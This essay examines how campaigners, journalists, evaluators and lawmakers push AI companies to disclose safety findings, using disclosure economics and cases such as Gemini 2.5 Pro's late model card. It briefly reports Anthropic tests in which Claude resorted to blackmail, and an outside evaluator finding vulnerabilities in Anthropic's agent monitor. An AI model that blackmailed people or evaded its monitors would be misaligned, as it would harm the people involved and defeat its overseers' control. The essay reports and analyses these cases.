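# How outsiders can influence what AI researchers disclose about safety

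## What do AI researchers disclose about safety, and who outside wants to change it?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it is now done at the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Outsiders learn about their findings mainly from research papers and system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The companies largely choose what to include in both, and some findings appear in neither.

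Many campaigners, journalists, academics, professional evaluators, officials and scientists who work elsewhere want to change what AI researchers disclose about safety, though they have no authority inside the researchers' laboratories. They mostly press for more disclosure, so that safety findings reach people outside the group that holds them. Sometimes they want a finding withheld because it could help someone do damage. Their position depends a good deal on the kind of finding.

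### What there is to disclose

The most familiar safety disclosure is a test result. Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it will, for example, help a user attack a computer network, and writes up the results. Outsiders want these results published on time. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delayed safety report on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025).

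Incidents are things that go wrong once a model is in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. In a case like that, the company has the conversation logs, while outsiders have to rely on court filings and news reports.

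Researchers can also disclose safety methods that other laboratories could copy, such as ways of training, monitoring or containing a model. The case for sharing them is that a dangerous model is a problem for everyone, whoever built it, so a technique that only one company uses protects people less than it could.

Outsiders usually want all of that shared, but they want researchers to withhold results that an attacker could use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company will publish its methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

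Some safety findings are useful to the public but risky to publish in full. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. The public has reason to want that result, but the full details would help anyone trying to get past the monitor. Safety methods can also help companies build stronger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, began as a safety technique, but it made chatbots good enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for stronger models. So a demand to publish safety research is incomplete unless it specifies which findings, in how much detail, and to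 whom.

### Who gets told

A company can disclose safety information to the public, a government, its rivals or an evaluator it trusts, and each can use it differently. The public can complain or switch to a competitor. A government can order changes or warn the people at risk. A rival can adopt a safety method or copy a trade secret. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can check the company's claims against material that the public never sees.

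Charnock and colleagues build their proposal on these differences. It covers models that companies use internally for sensitive work such as AI research, sometimes well before release. Developers would give the public high-level or redacted summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Some facts could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the code asks for a description of how a model has been used.

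The cryptography findings were disclosed in layers like this. The US government learned of them early, and Anthropic and OpenAI consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public later learned little more than that the weaknesses exist. Companies can also release models in layers. In September 2026, for example, Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

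But partial disclosure means that people who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator who can, and the company may want a say in what that evaluator publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

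### Why researchers share, and why they hold back

Many company researchers trained in universities, where the norm is to publish. That norm has grown stronger in AI. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share that offered open code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

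Self-interest supports the norm as long as the reward is scientific credit. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who withholds a result may lose the credit to someone else. In a commercial race, most of the reward comes at the end, to whoever ships the best product, so an intermediate result may be worth more as a secret. Companies have less reason to keep pure safety work secret than work that makes models more capable, because they can share a safety method without necessarily losing their lead, but the two kinds of work are often hard to separate.

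Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. Detailed records of how people use a model can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues argue that keeping such records private is an economically rational response to the risk of litigation. Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to improve their practices and publicize them in order to look "best in class". But when Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, some observers complained that the press had punished the company for its openness. Some researchers also withhold results because they sincerely fear misuse, the only one of these motives that outsiders often share.

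### How much gets published

Outsiders can count the papers a laboratory publishes but not the findings it keeps to itself. Strauss and colleagues made the most direct attempt at such a count. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find possible safety work, then used a language model to remove false matches. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight, of which 795 were academic and 383 corporate.

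On these numbers, the companies don't look especially silent about safety. Safety and reliability made up 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities' when the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies' generative AI papers also get more attention, averaging 78 citations each against 22 for the universities'.

Research on what happens after release is thin. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while universities published 53. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. That may be right, but only 6% of university papers dealt with these high-stakes matters, and universities have no product to protect. Lack of access to usage data, which they also stress, would better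 explain the low university share.

The study leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their tests on particular models. It sorts papers by title and abstract, and it did not gather papers from Meta's website. Its most important limit is that it doesn't measure how much research went unpublished, so its 383 papers could be nearly everything the companies found or a small fraction of it. The study found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so corporate secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

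Only staff reports describe what happens before publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times article that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were embargoed for up to six months and others were never published, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting Google's image. All these accounts rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. DeepMind responded, according to Joshua Berkowitz's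 blog, that clear rules spare researchers wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

Similar complaints have come from other companies:

- At Meta, management added a further review before its Fundamental AI Research laboratory could publish. The Information reported that Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory, mused to colleagues about quitting as its chief scientist.
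- At OpenAI, Miles Brundage left in 2024 after leading the team that worked on readiness for highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to face problems over research they wanted to publish.
- Also at OpenAI, at least two employees reportedly quit because the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings on AI and the economy, in the Wired report that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes. The company replied that it had only widened the economic team's scope, as CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) records.

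Conference data show a loosely similar trend. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that the share with industry funding declined after 2020, but cautions that this does not necessarily mean industry is less present in AI research. The industry papers that still appear document their methods better than academic papers do. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

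Several big laboratories seem to have become choosier about what they publish. It is much less clear whether they have become choosier about safety findings in particular, since most of these reports concern commercially sensitive or embarrassing research in general.

### The argument about hoarding

Some safety researchers suspect that companies keep important safety findings to themselves for commercial gain, a practice they call safety hoarding. A company might want to advertise its product as the safest, or to avoid giving regulators a reason to act. If they do hoard findings, teams at different companies spend scarce time solving the same problem, and a rival may build a more powerful model without a protection that already exists. In the self-driving car industry, researchers who asked why companies share so little crash data found that the companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive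 advantage.

Most unpublished work has more ordinary explanations. Writing a paper takes weeks, many results are small, and a team under pressure may prefer to start the next experiment. Researchers also have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a successful way of breaking a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that details of internal safeguards could help outside adversaries, and even misaligned models, evade those safeguards.

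From outside, a company that is hoarding a safety technique looks the same as one that has just been too busy to publish it. Knowing whether the company has told anyone about the technique helps to distinguish the two. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep a technique off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator or an evaluator with decent security. A company that refuses to tell them too needs some other justification.

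### How outsiders push, and how to tell whether it worked

Outsiders have tried several approaches:

- Public pressure uses publicity to raise the reputational, commercial or political cost of a company's conduct.
- Rankings grade companies against one another or against their own promises, in the hope that none of them wants to come last.
- Legal complaints ask a regulator or a court to enforce a duty.
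- Invited evaluators work by agreement with the company, and usually accept confidentiality in return for access.
- Journalists and campaigners cultivate employees, who may know of findings that management would rather not release.
- Personal persuasion goes straight to the researcher, and suits cases where someone wants a dangerous result kept quiet, since a public campaign would advertise it.

Companies often change their practices, so a campaign can get credit for a change that would have happened anyway. A convincing case that a campaign caused a change needs a demand stated beforehand, a dated response that matches it, and no better explanation, such as a new law, a rival's example or a plan already under way that fits the timing.

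Coakley and colleagues found little evidence overall that conference checklists sped up improvements in how AI researchers document their experiments. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, introduced a checklist in 2019 to get authors to document their experiments properly, and other conferences followed. Documentation improved afterward, but it had already been improving for years. The researchers compared the rate of improvement before and after the checklists for seven items at five conferences. The rate rose in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. The exception was descriptions of computer hardware, where the rate rose at every conference, and steeply at NeurIPS, so the checklists may well have worked for that item.

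A case from November 2026 is harder to judge. Contracts at Google DeepMind forbade staff to criticise the company, even after they left. Employees petitioned to remove the clause, and by the time The A.V. Club published *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google had begun dropping it from new contracts but not from old ones. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who protested against Google's work for Israel, with helping to force the reversal.

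Google's response met part of the demand, but its cause is less clear. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, so Liguori was far from alone. Google also told the Washington Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, so it gave up very little by dropping the clause from new contracts. Some kind of pressure probably contributed, but it is unclear how much of it came from Liguori.

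## When does it pay a company to reveal bad news?

A company that has just tested a new model knows more about the model's dangers than anyone outside. It has an obvious reason to publish good results, and it may seem safer to keep quiet about bad ones. Since about 1980, economists have studied the same problem in markets where a seller knows the quality of a product, buyers don't, and no law makes the seller tell them. They found that silence protects the seller only under certain conditions, some of which outsiders can change.

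### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the central argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but can't lie. Without a label, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so the seller may as well give the true number.

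Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing too. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above that average have a reason to reveal their grades. This continues until only the student with the lowest grade has nothing to gain from revealing it.

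Grossman chose a case that favours secrecy. His seller is a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again, so his argument doesn't depend on competition or on the seller having a reputation to protect. That makes it relevant to AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models. But it does depend on claims being easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a named test, with the method described, is closer to the diamond's weight than "our safest model yet", which is like the doctor's claim.

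Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but not falsify them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman does best to disclose everything. When the buyer can take in only a few of the items, however, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported.

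System cards raise the same difficulty. If a developer runs twenty tests and writes up the best five, readers can discount the good news accordingly only if they know it ran twenty. Milgrom mentions that a seller might conceal how much data it has, but doesn't analyze that case.

### When publishing is costly

In practice, many companies stay silent without everyone assuming the worst. One standard explanation, from Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, is that disclosure has a downside for the firm. As Smith explains, the firm may have to spend money producing and verifying the evidence, or the evidence may help its competitors.

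Suppose q measures how reassuring a company's test results are, from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), with every value equally likely. Customers, investors and officials value the company at whatever they believe q to be. Publishing reveals q but costs the company c. If the company stays silent, outsiders have to guess q, and the company may face a penalty p, such as bad press about secrecy.

Companies with results above some threshold t will publish, and those below it will stay silent. Outsiders can work this out, so they value a silent company at t/2, the average of everything below the threshold. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

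t − c = t/2 − p, so t = 2(c − p)

| Cost of publishing (c) | Penalty for silence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share that publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |

A cost of 0.3 silences 60% of companies because silence becomes less damaging as more companies choose it. Suppose outsiders first assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Then only companies below 0.3 keep quiet, since publishing would cost them more than they would gain. But the average silent company is then at 0.15, which makes silence less damaging, so companies up to 0.45 join in. That raises the average again, and the process repeats until the threshold settles at 0.6. Because of this feedback, any change in c or p moves the threshold by twice as much.

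The same feedback can help outsiders. When the cost of publishing, c, is 0.3, a penalty of 0.2 for silence lowers the threshold for publishing from 0.6 to 0.2. Everyone publishes if the penalty is at least as large as the cost, and nobody does if the cost exceeds the penalty by 0.5 or more.

The cost c is what a company loses by publishing at all, apart from the embarrassment of a bad result, which q already covers. Observers who complained that the press had punished Anthropic for reporting its blackmail tests were in effect complaining that c had risen. If such coverage raised c from 0.2 to 0.3, with no penalty for silence, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and a fifth of all companies would stop publishing. A campaign that adds 0.1 to both c and p leaves the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them.

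Companies also have reason to dislike disclosure rules even when they publish willingly. With c at 0.3 and no penalty, companies average 0.38 after disclosure costs. They would average 0.5 if they could all commit to silence in advance, and 0.2 if a law made them all publish. Smith notes that in this model a firm would prefer to commit never to disclose. It publishes a good result only because silence would make it look worse.

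The example treats c as the same for every company, which fits safety methods poorly because rivals may most want to copy a very effective method. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news can provoke another party, such as a competitor, to act against the firm. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. A laboratory in that position might publish a decent way of monitoring its models and keep its best one secret.

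Sometimes the evidence is too complicated to convey. Grossman's answer is a warranty. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. Buyers should then be suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover, since the promise costs little to a seller whose product is good. An AI company could accept liability for specified harms in the same way. But Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. He noted, for example, that the companies selling burglar alarms didn't offer him theft insurance, though he could buy it elsewhere.

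### When nobody knows whether there is anything to reveal

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings, as with their own earnings forecasts. The risk of helping competitors can't explain this. The explanation that became standard is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Silent firms therefore include both those hiding bad news and those with no news.

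To see the effect in the same example, set c and p to zero and let L be the probability that a company holds test results. Companies without results make up a share 1 − L of the total and average 1/2. Companies hiding results below the threshold make up a share Lt and average t/2. The company at the threshold is indifferent when t equals the average of the whole silent group, which gives:

L t²/2 + (1 − L)t − (1 − L)/2 = 0

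If L is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.41, so companies that hold results hide the worst 41% of them even though publishing is free. If L is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.24. If outsiders are certain that the company has results, the threshold is zero and the original unravelling argument applies. The share of silent companies that are hiding results also rises with L, from about 29% when L is 0.5 to about 68% when L is 0.9.

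So an outsider can make a test result harder to hide by proving that the company ran the test, even without learning the result. This proof may be much easier to get than the result. A job advertisement, a remark at a conference or an invoice from a testing firm might be enough.

Bad news from elsewhere can also prompt a company to disclose its own. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn something unfavourable on their own. A manager who has been withholding a mediocre result may now release it to show that things aren't as bad as investors fear, but this also reveals that the firm already had the information. For example, if a journalist reports that a model gives alarming advice about weapons, and the developer promptly releases months-old tests showing a milder problem, outsiders learn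 about the problem and that the developer had kept quiet about it.

Companies probably stay silent in some cases because of the costs of disclosure, and in others because outsiders are unsure whether they have anything to disclose. Smith argues that costs are the more likely reason when managers clearly have the information, while Dye's account, which relies on uncertainty, suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at unknown times. On that reasoning, uncertainty is a weak explanation when a large developer releases a model without a safety report, since everyone expects such a company to have run tests. It better explains silence about incidents and internal research. Outsiders often don't know whether there is anything to ask about, so a company can keep quiet without attracting much suspicion.

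### What outsiders can change

Public campaigns mainly affect p, by making silence more damaging to a company. The model implies that campaigns should put at least as much pressure on companies that publish nothing as on companies that publish something unflattering. Rankings can have the same effect by giving no marks for a missing document. A ranking that scores only the problems companies admit to would raise c instead.

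Legal complaints also raise p, but the effect depends on whom the law penalises. Marinovic and Varas (2016) find in *No news is good news* that firms make fewer positive disclosures when they risk being sued for hiding unfavourable information. If companies with bad news come forward to avoid a lawsuit, outsiders can infer that a silent company has nothing terrible to hide, so a company with fairly good news no longer needs to pay to prove that its news is good.

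Suppose that in the worked example c stays at 0.3, but a court reliably imposes a penalty of 0.9 on any company that hides a result below 0.2. The worst fifth of companies now publish. The silent ones average 0.5, so the other companies need a result above 0.8, rather than 0.6, for publishing to be worthwhile. The share that publishes is still 40%, so someone counting reports would see no change, but half of the published results are now bad news that outsiders would otherwise have missed. That is probably a good trade for safety.

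Safe harbours and confidential channels reduce c. A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if it discloses in an approved way. A confidential channel lets it inform a government or an evaluator without informing its competitors, but the public may learn nothing. The theory offers limited help in weighing this drawback because researchers have given little attention to the choice of audience, as *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* (Jorgensen, Li and Melumad, 2022) points out.

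Leaks and outside evaluators raise L. An employee who reveals that a test exists can increase the pressure to publish it without sharing any results. An evaluator can do the same by announcing which model it examined and when. An evaluator negotiating with a company might therefore accept limits on publishing detailed findings but insist on the right to say that the evaluation took place. If a contract forbids even that, the company continues to benefit from the public's uncertainty about whether there was an evaluation.

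### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

So far L has been a fixed number, but a company can lower it by not running tests, which leaves it with no bad results to hide. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem for products that may be dangerous. They found that a duty to disclose is better for consumers if what firms know is held fixed. But firms may investigate less under such a duty because they can no longer hide bad findings, and in some cases this makes voluntary disclosure the better system.

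In Dye's version of the example, suppose that L is 0.5 and disclosure is voluntary. An untested company has to stay silent, and outsiders value it at about 0.41. A company that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so its value averages about 0.59. Testing is therefore worth up to 0.17 to the company. Now suppose that the law requires companies to publish any results they have, and that they all obey. Silence then shows only that a company hasn't tested, so outsiders value a silent company at 0.5. A company that tests also averages 0.5, so it gains nothing from testing, and even a small cost is enough to deter it.

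This is a valid objection to a law that covers only the results a company already has. It is weaker against a law that also requires testing, though a company could still choose easy tests or stop looking once it suspected trouble. AI developers also have reasons to test that the example ignores. They need to find faults to fix them, and customers may later run into a fault that the developer didn't find.

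Grossman worried instead that disclosure laws tend to be very broad. If a law requires sellers to reveal every material fact, a disappointed buyer can always claim afterwards that the seller left something out. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much irrelevant information that buyers can't tell who is selling a good product. A long system card could have the same fault. But Grossman urged extreme caution about using his conclusion to guide policy, because his main result doesn't hold when disclosure is costly, as it usually is for AI companies.

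### What the models leave out

In these models, a company is a single decision-maker that cares only about what outsiders think of it right now. Real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, as Smith acknowledges. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear being sued if they delay.

Pressure to disclose can also come from a company's own staff. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may push to publish it as a matter of conscience, even if it hurts the company's image. Managers who block publication risk damaging morale among staff who joined to work on safety, and some may leave, as at least two OpenAI employees reportedly did over economic research. In the model's terms, this is an internal penalty for silence, and it could matter more than anything a campaigner does, especially at a company that struggles to replace its best researchers.

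The same result can also be bad news to one audience and good news to another. A test showing that a model can break into computer networks may alarm an official and impress an investor. A company might publish such a result as an advertisement, or hide it from the government while hinting at it to customers. Pressure from one audience can therefore be too weak to offset what the company gains from another.

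In the models, disclosure can harm the firm, but they leave out misuse, which is their most serious omission. Some safety findings would give a stranger the means to hurt someone. Unravelling can be harmful when it involves these findings, because a company under suspicion may publish dangerous details to show that it isn't hiding anything worse. The risk of misuse also gives companies a respectable excuse for silence, which outsiders can't easily check unless a regulator or trusted evaluator has seen the finding.

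## Does public pressure make AI companies disclose more?

Publicity can make silence more damaging to a company, but a campaign has to make it damaging enough to change the company's decision. Animal-welfare groups have pressured food companies this way for years, and some people who now campaign on AI learned the method there.

### A method from the egg industry

Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals want food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They start with a demand that anyone can check, such as buying only cage-free eggs by a certain year. They may first raise it in friendly private meetings, arguing that the change would help the company's image as well as the hens. If the company refuses, they turn to petitions, protests and bad publicity, and keep adding pressure until it gives in.

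Lewis Bollard, who funded animal welfare groups at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Many were only promises at first, but companies have mostly kept them. By his figures, 88% of the companies that had promised to go cage-free by the end of the previous year had done so.

Campaigners explain this record by saying that a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost more than making the change. Switching to cage-free eggs raises the price of one ingredient by a modest percentage, so even a moderately sized campaign can make refusing more expensive.

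Policy institutes write expert reports on AI, and protest groups call for a halt to its development, but supporters of the method say few organisations have paid staff who press one AI company at a time for one specific change. Tyler Johnston, who used to run campaigns at The Humane League, founded The Midas Project to do this.

### Does the method fit AI?

One objection is that AI campaigners often don't know exactly what to ask for. A food company can promise to meet a published cage-free standard, but if an AI company promises "external audits", someone still has to decide who audits, which tests they run and which models they cover. Companies readily make vague promises because nobody can show that they broke them.

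Animal campaigners wanted companies to use healthier breeds of chicken but didn't know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to commit to whatever breeds a named certifier approved once its research was finished. AI campaigners who don't know exactly what to ask for could do the same if they had a certifier that everyone trusted. Some demands are already precise, such as publishing a system card on the day a model is released.

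Gaining leverage over an AI company is harder than over a food company. Switching eggs has a limited cost, while an AI company that falls behind its rivals may believe it is giving up an enormous market. Its customers are also harder to mobilise than ordinary consumers, since much of its money comes from businesses and investors. Campaigners reply that competition also makes small disruptions more damaging, so a distracted management team or a few lost recruits could hurt an AI company more than a supermarket. They can also approach business customers, as animal groups have done with the customers of catering firms, or pick a smaller target. The Midas Project began with Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI coding agent, because Johnston thought it was building risky systems, lagged on safety and would have to respond to a campaign.

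The objection that outsiders lack leverage is much stronger against a demand to stop building models than against a demand to publish test results. A company that already has the results gives up far less by publishing them than by halting work, so asking for a system card is closer to asking a food company to switch to cage-free eggs than asking for a pause is.

A campaign could also make its targets less open. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston discusses advertisements that quoted AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe to attack their companies' safety policies. Executives who see this may stop giving warnings. A company that has published an inadequate safety policy may conclude that publishing nothing would have caused it less trouble. Johnston prefers to reward partial progress. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a commitment on chicken welfare,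 Mercy For Animals publicly commended it, which showed competitors that they could earn praise by moving first.

Some readers disagreed with Johnston. One replied that if executives think their product might kill everyone, the public should know and has every reason to be outraged that they are building it. Another thought company leaders were very unlikely to go quiet, because others would then take over the public debate. This reader wanted both more praise and more attacks, from different groups. Johnston answered that, in his experience, attacking cage-free reform as a "scam" had only spread the false belief that it did nothing for hens. The reader conceded the point about attacking small improvements, but radical groups might still help moderate ones in other ways.

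### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within about a week. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

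Nobody had run a campaign with a formal demand, but the article made the remedy obvious, and OpenAI's response matched it closely. OpenAI also faced other pressures. Two leaders of a major safety team had just resigned, staff were upset, and a court might not have upheld a threat to take back earned equity. Still, OpenAI kept the terms until the article appeared and dropped them within days, which is hard to explain without the press coverage.

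The new terms let former employees speak, but did not themselves make any safety findings public. OpenAI later published its full whistleblowing policy, though only after the media reports about non-disparagement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* that no other company it assessed had published its policy in full.

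OpenAI also went further than Google DeepMind, which began dropping its own clause in 2026, but only from new contracts. One likely reason is that OpenAI's threat to people's equity made its terms much harder to defend.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they voluntarily promised to assess models for serious risks before deploying them, to be open about the results, and to explain what part governments played in the testing. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for free and published nothing about its safety tests.

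Journalists were the first to notice the missing model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a model card at the production launch. Yet, as TIME later pointed out, Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google had broken promises to governments by not publishing the card.

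A week later, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of particular tests. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

PauseAI, a protest group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, claims in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) that Google published the card "under pressure". The timing gives this some support, since Doshi had tied the card to the production launch but Google released it while still calling the model a preview. But Google had already promised a card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, suspected that the testing wasn't finished, in which case Google may have published once it had results to report. Most likely, Google was going to publish the card anyway and did so sooner because of press coverage.

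PauseAI then took up the case. Its members met outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June and held a mock trial on the doorstep, which Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, described for a local newspaper. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people, but about 60 came, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Although PauseAI's ultimate goal is a moratorium, it asked Google for three much smaller things:

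- to count a model as deployed once the public can use it
- to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- to state, for each model, which government agencies and outside groups tested it, and exactly when.

The protest did little to bring about the longer report that Google published in late June. The company had said in May that a fuller report would accompany the final version of the model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest card 27 June, three days before the protest.

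PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament. On 29 August, 60 British legislators made the same three demands in an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said it had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London, and that other companies had apparently broken their promises too.

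Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Its statement did not define deployment or give a timetable. But Google did tell TIME, after declining to tell Fortune in April, that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, only after the public release. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

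This admission was awkward because government testing is largely meant to find problems before the public gets the model. Google had kept quiet about it for months, and the only obvious reasons to reveal it that week were the letter and TIME's questions. Of everything Google published about the model, campaigners can most plausibly claim credit for this disclosure.

Google published a model card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, when it launched the model on 18 November 2025, 81 days after the letter. It called this release a "preview", but this time it didn't use the label as a reason to delay the card. In the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the company named the same three testers and said that the UK institute had received early access. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it also promised more essential information than previous cards had given.

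So Google had largely adopted the legislators' view of deployment in practice, at least for this model, without agreeing to it in writing. The legislators had less success with their request for detail about testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) attributes its outside findings on chemical, biological and nuclear risks to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)". A reader can see that Apollo tested the model, for example, but can't tell from those passages which evaluator made which finding.

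It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the letter. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 in September. Google also revised its safety framework that month. All of this happened between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, and any of it could have led to better documentation. Google's relationship with the UK institute was also growing closer, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership. The letter may have helped, but Google might well have published a model card for Gemini 3 promptly without it.

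### Grok 4 and the card that came six weeks late

Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 (the date in Microsoft's *Grok 4* listing) without a system card. The release drew extra attention because an earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler in public posts.

Much of the pressure came from researchers at rival companies. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's release "reckless" and wondered which tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor, but that the lack of any safety information was "completely irresponsible". Both worked for companies that stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment, but they were also better placed than most critics to know what a competent developer would have done.

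Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, then tried to defend the company by saying it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He gave no results, but outsiders now knew that xAI had some to publish. When Nolan asked whether a safety report existed or would be published, xAI didn't answer.

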